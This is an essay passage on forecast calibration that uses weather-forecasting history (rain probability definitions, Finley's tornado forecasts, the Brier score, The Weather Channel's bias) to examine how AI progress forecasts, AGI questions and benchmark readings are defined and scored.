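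Keren's point about related cases is more complicated for AI. Storms are related because the same rules govern them, and each one still adds new information. Many AI questions are related only because they share a trend, so feedback on a coding test helps a forecaster predict the result of a mathematics test but teaches her little about how well she uses probabilities.

Professionals can meet this kind of break even in a field they have mastered. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports had unexpectedly lost their heat shielding, so experience of ordinary fires no longer applied. Klein regards the ability to notice that a situation is abnormal as a mark of expertise, but he and Kahneman agree that people's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuitions are sound. An AI forecaster's confidence that the trend will hold, or that it is about to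 break, is therefore weak evidence that the forecast is right.

### Does this rule out calibrated forecasts of AI?

There is a simple argument that it does:

1. Forecasters can be calibrated only where conditions repeat.
2. Conditions in AI do not repeat.
3. So nobody can make calibrated forecasts of AI.

The first premise rests on a confusion between calibration and skill. Anyone who says 50% before every flip of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated, and in the Istanbul study, assigning equal chances to every price range was at first about as well calibrated as the students' own forecasts. Kahneman and Klein's two conditions are for skilled intuition, which is closer to resolution. Calibration has a weaker requirement, that a forecaster's confidence match how often she is right. She can meet it in an irregular environment by giving wide ranges, though she needs some idea of how wide to make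 them.

According to a result in probability theory, a forecaster should always expect to be calibrated in the long run if her probabilities are consistent with one another and she learns each outcome before making her next forecast. If she has to make all the forecasts before learning any outcomes, she should expect this only if she regards the events as independent.

The second half of this result matters for long-range forecasts of AI. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 thinks there is an even chance that progress will speed up sharply by 2030, and she has ten questions that will all come out "yes" if it does and "no" if it doesn't. She sensibly gives each of them 50%. In 2030 the dot on her reliability diagram will be at either 0% or 100%, so she will look badly calibrated either way, even if her reasoning was faultless. Even an ideal forecaster, then, should not expect a good-looking diagram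 from one batch of questions that all depend on one trend.

The second premise is true of some AI questions and false of others.

Forecasters of AI capabilities a year or so ahead mostly do have repeating conditions to rely on. Trends in test scores and task lengths have been regular enough for people to extend, and the AI Digest respondents' 80% ranges for 2025 were close to calibrated. But 2025 was not a hard test, because Epoch's index rose steadily that year. The persuasion tournament's forecasters made predictions in 2022 for 2025, and AI progress accelerated in between. Their forecasts of AI test scores were much too low, although the acceleration may explain only part of the error.

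Larrick and Feiler note that in sports betting, experts' estimates of the margin by which one football team will beat another are accurate over many games, but experts cannot reliably say which teams will do better than the estimate. Extending the current AI trend is similar to the first task, and predicting when the trend will bend is similar to the second. The second task is hard in betting because the published margin already reflects the useful cues, whereas in AI hardly anyone has seen enough bends to know what the cues are. People may therefore still learn to predict bends in AI trends.

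For the arrival date of human-level AI, the premise is much closer to the truth. The first arrival can happen only once, so feedback comes too late to improve the forecast. Armstrong and Sotala argued on theoretical grounds that the task is "simply not suited for good expert performance". They then examined 257 predictions about AI made since the 1950s and could extract a date from 95. The experts contradicted one another considerably, and the most common prediction, among experts and others alike, was that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

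Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this mistaken result to the way they had built and read a spreadsheet, and they agreed with her. The case against experts is therefore weaker than their paper made it look, and the paper no longer supports the claim that AI researchers know no more than the public. Their theoretical argument doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Today's forecasters have better data, but this matters little for that argument because the data are about systems below the level in question. Hogarth and colleagues treat predictions beyond the range of past observations as wicked for this reason.

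A forecaster can still be calibrated about arrival dates if she treats AI as one of many technologies. She could give an 80% range for the arrival date of each of fifty inventions, and if she is calibrated, about forty of those ranges should contain the true date. Whether AI belongs in that group is a matter of judgment, and people who expect AI to speed up its own development will say it doesn't. If she agrees with them, she has no record of similar cases to use in deciding how wide her range for AI should be.

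**Social effects** vary in how regular they are. Larrick and Feiler note that human behaviour is often hard to predict because it has many hidden causes, and Shanteau found that experts did worse when they had to judge behaviour. The AI Digest respondents likewise did worse on revenue and public concern than on test scores. Some social quantities follow trends for a while, and revenue may be one of them. Laws, elections and public panics seem less likely to, and over decades they come close to what Kahneman and Klein describe as an unpredictable environment.

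Social forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict, because people can act on them. A weather forecast doesn't affect whether it rains. If forecasters warn that AI will cause mass unemployment and a government responds by restricting AI, the jobs that survive will count against the forecasters when someone scores them, even if they would have been right without the restriction. The typhoid doctor had the opposite problem, because making his predictions caused them to come true.

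## Events defined in advance and measured by someone else

Unlike the typhoid doctor, a rain forecaster does not judge whether her own predictions came true. Before she forecasts a 30% chance of rain, the Weather Service has defined what counts as rain (0.01 inch or more), where it must fall and in which 12 hours. A gauge then measures how much fell. The gauge often belongs to her own agency, so the check is less independent than an outside audit, but her beliefs and hopes can't change the amount of water in the gauge.

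Meteorologists had to choose that definition and then keep to it. Wilks writes in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts* that the official meaning of a rain probability is the same now as in 1965. In 1968 J. H. Curtiss proposed that the number should instead mean the share of the area expected to get wet. The meteorologist Edward Epstein replied that the chance of rain at a point suited users better, and that explaining areal coverage to the public would complicate matters needlessly.

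Verbal forecasts were even vaguer. According to *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting*, some forecasters used "chance" to mean 50%, and others used it for probabilities below 20%.

### What forecasters thought they were predicting

In May and June 1972 Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler sent 1,015 questionnaires to Weather Service offices across the country. They hoped to reach every meteorologist who had experience with rain probabilities, and a sample of the technicians who also forecast them. They got 689 back (Murphy and Winkler 1974, *Probability Forecasts*). Response rates ranged from 58% in the western region to 89% in the central one, largely because regional officials drew up their lists differently. About half of the questionnaires listed the possible answers in reverse order, so that the researchers could check whether the order influenced people's choices.

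The forecasters did not agree on what a rain probability should mean:

| Preferred meaning | Share of forecasters |
|---|---|
| Chance of rain at a point, averaged over the forecast area (official) | 40.1% |
| Chance of rain somewhere in the area | 35.6% |
| Share of the area expected to get rain | 14.5% |
| Other answers | 9.8% |

A forecaster can prefer one definition and still apply another, so the survey does not show that 60% of forecasters were applying the wrong one. But the replies indicated that forecasters did not always use the official definition in their work. Murphy and Winkler mention that the type of precipitation, the amount and the local terrain seemed to affect which definition people used. The nationwide programme had been running for seven years by then, and issuing these probabilities was part of the respondents' job.

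The disagreement was still present when Williams, Phan and colleagues (2015) surveyed more than 155 meteorologists and broadcasters for *Through the Eyes of the Experts*. The respondents were highly confident in their own definitions, but the definitions varied. Only 8% thought the profession used the term consistently, while 43% saw little or no consistency. Some of the variation arose because people split a 12-hour probability into shorter periods or applied a probability for one point to a whole warning area.

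Members of the public have the same trouble. Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), in *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, gave a questionnaire to 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, most of them students. Only 39% chose the official meaning of a 30% forecast, and 56% thought it referred to rain somewhere in the area. Yet 90% chose the correct reading of an 80% forecast, which was worded as "80% chance of precipitation" for some and "20% chance of no precipitation" for others. Most people therefore understood the probability but not which event it referred to. Dropping the numbers would not have helped, since only 28% chose the official meaning of the forecast "precipitation is likely today".

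American forecasters became well calibrated about an event that most of them would have preferred to define differently. The St. Louis experiment of 1972–73 suggests how this was possible.

### Rain at a point and rain somewhere

The fourteen St. Louis forecasters gave eight numbers for each 12-hour period: the average chance of rain at a point in the metropolitan area, the chance at each of five named gauges, the chance of rain at one or more of twenty gauges across the area, and the share of the twenty that would record rain. Winkler and Murphy sent out careful definitions beforehand, with a map, and printed the definitions again on the response sheets.

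| | Average forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rain at a point | 0.229 | 0.227 |
| Share of the area getting rain | 0.229 | 0.227 |
| Chance of rain somewhere in the area | 0.240 | 0.332 |

The point forecasts were almost exactly right on average over 771 sets. The forecasters had not just repeated the base rate, because rain had fallen in only 18.4% of such periods at the official gauge between 1950 and 1964. The point forecasts were a little too high at the bottom of the probability scale and a little too low at the top. The forecasts of rain somewhere were too low across the whole scale.

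All twenty gauges stayed dry in 66.8% of the periods, and all twenty recorded rain in 10.9%. In the other 22.3%, which made up two-thirds of the periods with any rain, only some gauges recorded rain. Because of these mixed periods, rain somewhere in the area was about 1.46 times as common as rain at a typical gauge. The forecasters' average probability for rain somewhere in the area, however, was only 1.05 times their average probability for rain at a typical gauge.

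One explanation is that the forecasters lacked feedback. They had years of practice with point probabilities, which the Weather Service scored, but nobody had scored their probabilities of rain somewhere in the area. Winkler and Murphy suggest that feedback and experience might have taught them to raise those probabilities.

The other explanation is that the forecasters were confused about what the figure meant. Rain at any one gauge is also rain somewhere in the area, so the area probability cannot be lower than the highest probability at a single gauge. The forecasters broke this rule in 59 of the 771 sets. In 689 sets they made the two probabilities equal, which is right only if any rain in the area is certain to reach that gauge. They put the area probability higher in 23 sets, and 11 of those came from one forecaster who contributed only 36 sets. The two forecasters who broke the rule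 most often also had the worst scores for rain somewhere in the area.

I think confusion explains the error better than lack of practice does. A forecaster who understood the definition but had never practised with it would have raised the area probability by the wrong amount, but these forecasters mostly didn't raise it at all. Their coverage forecasts also suggest confusion. They seem to have had no more practice with coverage than with rain somewhere in the area, but they got coverage right. The expected share of the area with rain mathematically equals the average chance at a point, so repeating the familiar figure happened to give the correct answer. In three-quarters of the sets, all eight numbers were identical.

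Tedium may also have played a part. A forecaster had to fill in 24 numbers on each shift, some of them at four in the morning, and copying one number down the sheet takes less thought than choosing each one.

Lack of feedback probably explains why confusion about what a rain probability refers to lasted so long. Some of the forecasters presumably agreed with the 35.6% in the survey who thought it should refer to the whole area. Their daily forecasts still matched the frequency of rain at a point, because their scores came from a gauge. If it rains too rarely after a forecaster's 40% forecasts, she can learn to say 30% without changing her idea of what the number refers to. That idea mattered only when Winkler and Murphy asked for a different kind of forecast. A second winter in which the forecasters saw scores for rain anywhere in the area would have tested this explanation.

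St. Louis in winter was also a mild test of the confusion. Epstein had worked out in 1966 how the two probabilities are related if rain falls in circular patches of equal size, scattered at random:

1 − area probability = (1 − point probability)^k, where k = (1 + 1/√Q)²

The chance of rain somewhere in a forecast area depends on the chance at each point and on the size of the rain patches relative to the area. Suppose the chance at each point is 20%. If each patch is a hundred times as large as the area, as in a big winter storm, the chance of rain somewhere in the area is about 24%. If the patches are the same size as the area, it is 59%, and if they are a quarter of the size, like scattered summer showers, it is 87%. So if one forecaster says 20% and means rain at a given point, and another says 20% and means rain somewhere in the area, their forecasts could agree closely in January and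 differ widely in July.

### Staff and software predicting different winds

Australia's Bureau of Meteorology had left its hourly wind forecast poorly defined for years, according to Loveday and colleagues. The automated system predicted the middle of the range of likely sustained winds on the hour, while the meteorologists who edited its output tended to predict something closer to the strongest sustained wind during the hour, because they needed that for wind warnings and fire danger ratings.

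Both had sensible aims, and each would have looked biased if scored against the other's target. Scores could not show who forecast better until someone defined what was being forecast. The Bureau's verification displays showed how far the two sets of numbers differed, which prompted staff to discuss the definition. They settled on forecasting both the expected ten-minute average wind on the hour and the expected peak ten-minute average within half an hour either side.

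The Bureau's scientists then found that a simple linear formula converted one quantity into the other. When they used it to predict the hourly peak in spring 2019, it beat both the automated and the official forecasts at every lead time. The automated forecasts had never aimed at the peak, so beating them shows little. The staff had been aiming closer to the peak but without a clear target, and the formula, which had one, did better.

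The measurement also has to match the event's definition. The Bureau's forecasters trusted weather stations more than interpolated maps, partly because the rainfall maps showed totals for the 24 hours to 9 a.m., while the forecasts covered a different 24 hours. The developers also left out stations that did not represent their surroundings, such as one on the edge of an exposed cliff.

### Rival definitions of general AI

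The best-known questions about AI are about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, which has no official definition for forecasters to use. Metaculus has two popular questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel has its own. The Metaculus dates below are from its list of questions on 26 July 2026. The institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026 and published the dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

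| Question | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a conversation test, a language-puzzle test and a school mathematics exam, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI | One system passes a two-hour adversarial conversation test, assembles a complicated model car, and reaches set scores on knowledge and programming tests | October 2032 |
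| LEAP | Most panellists agree that AGI exists, meaning AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

The dates span more than twenty years. Some of that spread is due to differences between the forecasters, since Metaculus draws on volunteers and LEAP on recruited specialists and superforecasters. The LEAP dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median panellist gave an 80% chance. They would be later if they included the possibility that AGI arrives after 2100 or never. The two Metaculus questions are a fairer comparison because they are on the same site and have similar numbers of forecasters (about 1,800 and 1,900). Their dates are four years apart.

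None of these definitions is a stricter version of another. A system could outperform professionals in every desk job but be unable to build a model car, or meet all the Metaculus criteria but be a mediocre lawyer.

Metaculus wrote its criteria in advance, as the Weather Service did for rain, but criteria that still work after several years of AI progress have been hard to write. For the weakly general system, Metaculus requires a conversation test of the kind used to award the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest last held in 2019. The system must also have had fewer than ten past papers of the school exam in its training data. That was reasonable when the question opened in 2020, but a model trained on a large part of the internet has presumably seen more than ten. Someone therefore has to judge whether a system that passes the exam but breaks the rule should count, and a forecaster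 has to predict both the technology and that judgment.

In the LEAP question, the people who forecast the event are among those who decide whether it has happened. They may judge honestly, but there is no independent measurement to check their judgment against. If half of them think a system qualifies and the other half think it still falls short in a few occupations, the date will depend on how they interpret the word "every".

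*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found a still larger effect of wording within a single survey of 2,778 AI researchers, conducted in 2023. The researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance that by 2047 unaided machines could accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey called "high-level machine intelligence". It gave an even chance of "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, only by 2116.

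An occupation seems to consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. It is hard to see how these two events could be 69 years apart. The two answers are inconsistent, as were those of the St. Louis forecasters who thought rain somewhere in the area was less likely than rain at one gauge.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the two wordings produced different forecasts. They point out that the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable, and that the questions differed in other ways. Researchers asked about full automation first had to consider particular occupations, which may have brought obstacles to mind. Only those asked about machine intelligence were told to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption. Whatever the cause, changing the wording moved the forecast by more than the difference between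 most experts' views on AI, and the respondents have no outcome yet from which to learn which answer was closer.

### Disputed readings

Questions about test scores look much more like questions about rain, because each has a number, a threshold and a date. But the number depends on how somebody runs and marks the test, and in 2026 this was often disputed.

In June 2026, METR published three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finding the length at which the model would succeed half the time. If the model succeeds at nearly everything, that length is longer than most of the tasks, and small choices in the analysis can change the estimate greatly. METR did not consider the June figures robust, and it treats any estimate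 above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, which is about a year and a half of progress if time horizons double every four months. A forecaster predicting GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon could therefore have been right or a year and a half off, depending on which value the question's organisers used.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to a test, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory. The foundation uses 62.7% to compare Astra with other models. OpenAI says Astra "saturates" the test.

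Both scores may be accurate. The standard harness tests all models under the same conditions, while the other tests this model with its own tools, and people can reasonably care about either result. But if a question had asked whether any system would reach 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026 without naming a harness, a forecaster who said 10% would get a Brier score of 0.01 or 0.81, depending on which harness was used to settle it. Neither Brier score would be much evidence of how well she judges AI progress.

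SWE-bench Verified has a different fault. A program marks answers to its 500 problems by running tests. In February 2026 OpenAI, which helped create the benchmark, published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder, in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, reports that at least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a programmer who solved everything correctly might score as low as 84%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores. Epoch AI has since rated the benchmark "Flawed".

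The flaws in SWE-bench Verified matter less for scoring forecasts than for judging how well AI can program. Forecasters in the AI Digest survey predicted the benchmark's published score, as did *AI 2027*, and those predictions can be checked against that score even if the tests are flawed. Similarly, a rain gauge under a tree can settle bets about its own reading, but the reading is poor evidence of how much rain fell. Some of the shortfall against the scenario in *AI 2027* might come from the tests rather than the pace of progress, although the best score in mid-2025 was also well below the 84% level.

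The wind instruments in Western Australia that stood at non-standard heights had a similar defect. The Bureau's forecasters could find that error by comparing those instruments with many other stations, but there is usually no second AI test that measures the same thing in the same way.

### AI questions that have a rain gauge

A question about AI resembles one about rain if its author has fixed the event in advance and if somebody other than the forecaster, and preferably other than the company being measured, reports the outcome by a settled method. Several kinds of question come close:

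| Question | Who measures it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A listed chipmaker's data-centre revenue next quarter | The company's audited accounts | Only indirectly about AI capability |
| Share of Americans who name computers or technology as the top national problem | A pollster repeating the same question | Sampling error, which matters when the share is below 1% |
| Gold-level result at this year's International Mathematical Olympiad | Markers, on newly written problems | Companies may choose their own markers |
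| Score on a named version of a test, with a named harness, run by the test's owner | The test's owner | The test may wear out |
| Annualized revenue of a private AI company | The company, or unnamed sources | Often one month's revenue multiplied by twelve |
| Arrival of AGI | A panel or a site's staff | No agreed event |

The persuasion tournament's Olympiad question relied on a good test, because an outside committee writes new problems each year and no model can have seen them in training. In July 2025 the competition's own markers graded the answers of Google DeepMind's system, while OpenAI recruited former medallists to grade its system's answers. Both systems reached the gold level, so the difference in marking didn't affect the question's outcome, but the question should have specified in advance which kind of marking counted.

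The questions near the top of the table are rarely the ones people most want answered, and rain forecasts have the same problem. In *Some Proposals for Modifying the Probability of Precipitation Program*, Sangster and Manker (1986), two Weather Service meteorologists, complained that their scoring system treated 0.01 inch of rain the same as six inches. A forecaster who says 10% and gets a hundredth of an inch, they wrote, does not feel as wrong as one who says 10% and gets a two-inch downpour. They proposed replacing the single threshold with three that the same gauge could check (a trace, 0.04 inch and 0.40 inch) and giving a probability for each.

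AI forecasters could copy this fairly easily. Question writers could list increasingly demanding events, specify the test version, harness, grader and deadline for each, and ask for a probability for every one. Forecasters who disagree about the meaning of AGI could then still be scored the same way, as the St. Louis forecasters were with the gauge. The harder events would need tests that don't exist yet, and those tests would have to last longer than SWE-bench Verified did.

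## Scoring rules and the pressures on a forecaster

A badly chosen score can make poor forecasts look excellent, even when everyone agrees on what happened. American meteorologists learned this in 1884 from a set of tornado forecasts.

### Finley's tornadoes

John Finley was a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, which ran the national weather service at the time. From March to May 1884 he forecast, usually twice a day, whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results, counting "favourable" as a forecast of a tornado, as Finley did:

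| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. He published his percentages, most of them above 95%, without comment. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

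Gilbert objected to the measure, which made Finley's forecasts look worse than they were. A tornado followed 28% of his "tornado" forecasts and 0.9% of his "no tornado" forecasts, so he could identify occasions when the danger was about 33 times as high. If he is scored as though he had been certain each time, his Brier score is 0.034, almost twice as bad as that of someone who always stated the base rate of 1.8%. If he had said "28%" and "0.9%" instead, his skill would have been 14%. This slightly overstates his skill, because nobody could have known those two figures until the season was over. Like the overconfident forecaster C in the earlier example, Finley was good at separating high-risk occasions from low-risk ones, but the probabilities his forecasts implied were badly calibrated.

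Within a few years, critics had proposed several replacements for the percentage of correct forecasts. Gilbert calculated that someone issuing 100 tornado forecasts at random would get about 1.8 of them right, and he subtracted those chance hits. The philosopher Charles Peirce imagined a mix of infallible and random forecasts that would produce the same table, and used the infallible share as the score. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed two more measures, but said he did not claim the later one had any scientific value.

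| Measure | Finley's result |
|---|---|
| Share of all forecasts that were correct | 0.966 |
| Gilbert: hits as a share of all tornadoes forecast or observed | 0.228 |
| Gilbert: the same, after removing lucky hits | 0.216 |
| Peirce: share of tornadoes forecast, minus share of tornado-free occasions with a false alarm | 0.523 |
| Doolittle, 1885 | 0.142 |
| Doolittle, 1888: improvement in the share correct over chance | 0.355 |

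The German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen concluded that no single number could measure how good a forecast was, and he preferred to tabulate what followed each kind of forecast. In the summer of 1883, cold weather in Hamburg followed 50% of the month-ahead forecasts of warm weather and 54% of those of cold weather, so these forecasts were no better than chance. For daily forecasts, the figures were 8% and 95%.

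Meteorologists also learned to compare forecasts with a baseline. H. H. Clayton argued in 1889 that forecasts become valuable only when they improve on what anyone familiar with the local climate could say. He thought the comparison should use the climate's past record, not the frequencies of the period being forecast, which nobody knows in advance. The Weather Service note *How "Good" is a Forecast?* (1972) lists the usual comparisons as climatology, persistence (assuming that the weather stays as it is) and the forecasts of another level of the organisation. The closest equivalent to persistence for AI is a trend line, which individuals in the persuasion tournament did not beat.

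### Why Brier squared the error

A measure can also change what forecasters say. A forecaster whose boss counts correct forecasts should say "tornado" only when she thinks the chance is above 50%. Even when Finley forecast a tornado, the chance was only about 28%, so she should never say it. Under Peirce's measure, each hit adds 1/51 and each false alarm subtracts 1/2,752, so a forecaster scored that way should say "tornado" whenever the chance is above 1.8%. The two forecasters could agree on the chance of a tornado and still issue opposite forecasts. CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, explains in its guide to verification that the best threshold for a yes-or-no forecast depends on the score in use.

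Meteorologists call it "hedging" when forecasters publish something other than what they believe in order to get a better score. Finley's critics do not seem to have discussed hedging, but Brier (1950) did in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He complained that forecasters were tempted to choose their forecasts to suit the verification system, since the score is often easier to analyse than the weather. He wanted a system that "cannot influence the forecaster in any undesirable way", and thought one was possible if forecasters stated probabilities.

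Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p and says q. With probability p it rains and her squared error is (1 − q)². Otherwise it is q². Her expected score is therefore:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

She can't change the first term on the right. The second is zero if she reports her true belief and positive otherwise. If she were scored on the plain gap between her probability and the outcome, her expected error would be p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. For a belief of 70% this equals 0.7 − 0.4q, which falls as q rises, so she would minimize it by claiming to be certain.

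| She believes 70% and says | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule strictly proper if the honest forecast is the only one with the best expected score. The Brier score meets this definition, although Brier did not use the term. This property answers the question "Why square anything?", which appears in the Weather Service note *Why the Brier Score is a "proper" scoring system* (1986).

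Brier's paper also describes a series of 85 rain forecasts from before forecasters had much practice with scoring. Rain followed only half of those given a probability between 80% and 100%, and Brier advised the forecaster to adjust his scale.

People usually want to compare skill, but a skill score worked out separately for each forecast and then averaged is not proper. Suppose the base rate is 10% and a forecaster believes that the chance of rain today is 30%. The score divides her squared error by the squared error of a base-rate forecast, which is 0.81 if it rains and 0.01 if it doesn't. Errors on dry days therefore count 81 times as much, and she would get the best expected score by forecasting about 0.5%. Murphy found that one form of skill score could lead to a lot of hedging, while another was almost strictly proper when computed over 100 or more forecasts, but few forecasters of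 AI have that many settled forecasts.

A proper score also doesn't measure everything people mean by a good forecaster. In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) imagine two people who each forecast rain for 1,000 days. Each person uses the probabilities 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% a hundred times each. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days at each probability below 50% and on 99% of the days at each probability above it. She is badly calibrated, yet her Brier score is better, at about 0.09 compared with about 0.17 for the first forecaster.

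Nane and Cooke present this as a weakness of the score, but the second forecaster distinguished wet days from dry ones almost perfectly. Like forecaster C, she only needs to relabel her probabilities.

### Scores inside the weather service

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguishes three things that people confuse. Consistency, or honesty, is the match between what forecasters believe and what they publish. Quality is the match between forecasts and outcomes. Value is the benefit people get from using forecasts to make decisions. Verification measures quality but can't directly measure honesty, because the archive contains only what forecasters published, not what they believed.

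A forecast's value can also differ from its quality. In 1890 a writer named Nichols argued that the more important an event is, the lower the probability needed to justify a warning. A probability high enough for a tornado warning, he wrote, might be too low for an ordinary forecast. A forecaster who states a probability can let each user decide whether it is high enough to act on, as Diemer wanted, so she has less reason to move the number away from what she believes.

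The Weather Service routinely checked the quality of its forecasts. By 1967 its central region had a verification printout, and Lawrence Hughes of the regional office wrote an 18-page memorandum on how to use it to improve rain probabilities. The service could compare each office's forecasts with climatology and with those of other offices, as in the western trial of 1965–66. In their 1972 survey, Murphy and Winkler asked forecasters what information they received about the accuracy of their own and others' forecasts, and whether it affected them.

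The St. Louis and Zierikzee experiments scored individual forecasters, but it is less clear how closely anyone did so in routine work. In the Northern Territory in 2016, forecasters had no access to their results. Today's forecasters also edit maps that colleagues or models have produced, so it is hard to attribute the rain probability the public sees to one person.

Scores don't seem to have carried much of a penalty either. The National Weather Service instructs managers in its verification policy not to use scores as the standard for rating an individual's performance, because scores alone seldom capture the quality of a set of forecasts. An individual's scores are kept private between the forecaster and the office's management. This probably helps with honesty, since a forecaster whose promotion depended on a score would look for ways to improve it. It also makes fear of a bad score a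 poor explanation for why rain forecasts are well calibrated.

Professional pride may explain more, and meteorologists acquire it early. Decker's *Experiences with a Probabilistic Forecasting Game for Meteorology Students* reports that over 1,000 students take part in WxChallenge, a forecasting contest between American universities. They forecast single values, not probabilities. Decker runs a game at Rutgers University in New Jersey in which students give eight probabilities a week, and the penalty for each rain forecast is ten times its squared error. Students also give a temperature range, with a penalty of one point for each degree of the range's width and four points for each degree by which the temperature falls outside it.

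The temperature rule is proper for a 50% range, apart from some effects of rounding. Raising the top of the range by one degree adds one penalty point but avoids four if the temperature turns out higher. This is worthwhile if the chance of a higher temperature is more than one in four. The same reasoning applies at the bottom, so the best range leaves a quarter of the probability on each side. For the 80% ranges that surveys of AI forecasters often ask for, the penalty would have to be ten points per unit outside the range instead of four.

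Decker's students were not very well calibrated, even though they had a proper score, quick outcomes and rivals. Over four semesters and 6,688 rain forecasts, it rained 47% of the time when they said 30%, and 5% of the time when they said 0%. At the home station in New Brunswick, it rained only 12% of the time when they said 50%, partly because the game did not count traces of rain and the students had not adjusted for this. The worst temperature forecasters mostly gave ranges that were too narrow. Decker planned to show students their diagrams during the semester, but did not know whether this would help.

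### The audience

A proper score removes one motive for hedging but not the others. About half the forecasters in the 1972 survey said their impressions of how the public read the numbers affected their forecasts. Some moved their forecasts towards 0 or 100%, presumably to sound clearer, while others moved towards the base rate, which looks less rash. These opposite errors could partly cancel in an office's pooled results.

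The Brier score gives forecasters little reason to resist this kind of pressure. By the formula above, saying 80% while believing 70% worsens the score by 0.01 on average, compared with a typical score of about 0.1 for rain a day ahead, and smaller exaggerations worsen it much less. A forecaster who wants to avoid angry telephone calls can shift her forecasts by five percentage points without anyone noticing it in her score.

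Commercial forecasters have a larger audience to please. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (2008), Bickel and Kim compared the company's forecasts for 42 cities with hourly records of rain. They collected the forecasts from its website every day for 14 months, starting in November 2004. They selected one city in each state, then dropped eight whose weather station was too far away or at too different an elevation.

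The company's same-day forecasts were well calibrated from 40% to 90%, but not at low probabilities. Its most common same-day forecast was a 20% chance of rain, which it gave 4,930 times, and it rained on 5.5% of those occasions. Overall, its same-day forecasts averaged 23.2%, and it rained 18.0% of the time. The gap was larger in the warm season, when the forecasts averaged 26.2% and it rained 17.6% of the time.

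Bickel and Kim, who had help from Bruce Rose, a meteorologist at the company, give a technical explanation. The Weather Channel's forecasters changed a description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", instead of typing in probabilities. Software then made the smallest changes to the underlying numbers that would fit the new words. Any probability up to 29% counted as dry weather, so the software seems to have treated 5% and 20% as nearly the same.

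Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) gives a commercial reason. People are angry when it rains on a day forecast to be dry, and hardly notice when a day forecast to be wet turns out fine. Rose told Silver that the company would probably be in trouble if its rain forecasts had no bias.

The two explanations are compatible, but the data fit the software explanation better in one respect. The Weather Channel gave a 0% chance of rain in a quarter of its same-day forecasts, and a company worried mainly about unexpected rain would avoid that figure most. It also gave 10% only half as often as 20%, but this dip appears only in same-day and next-day forecasts, which its staff edited the most. The commercial motive may explain why nobody hurried to fix the software.

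The exaggerated 20% forecasts added only about 0.006 to the company's same-day Brier score of 0.095, but some users would have lost money by relying on them. For example, a builder who can cover fresh concrete for $100, and would lose $1,000 if rain fell on it uncovered, should cover it when the chance of rain is above 10%. He would therefore cover it whenever The Weather Channel said 20%. Since it rained on only 5.5% of those days, leaving the concrete uncovered would have cost him an average of $55.

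### What forecasters of AI stand to gain

A Weather Service forecaster earns the same salary whether she forecasts a 20% or a 40% chance of rain. Many forecasters of AI have more of a stake in what they predict. An executive who is raising money for data centres does better if investors expect powerful systems soon. A charity that asks donors to help prevent an AI catastrophe may benefit from the same expectation. A company that wants to avoid regulation of future systems may prefer people to think those systems are decades away, and a scientist who has spent years arguing that current methods are a dead end has a reputation to protect.

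These interests do not show that anyone's forecast is insincere. People who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to join AI companies or safety organisations, so jobs and forecasts would be correlated even if everyone were honest. Armstrong and Sotala tested the well-known suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time for them to see it, and found no support for it in their collection of predictions that gave a date.

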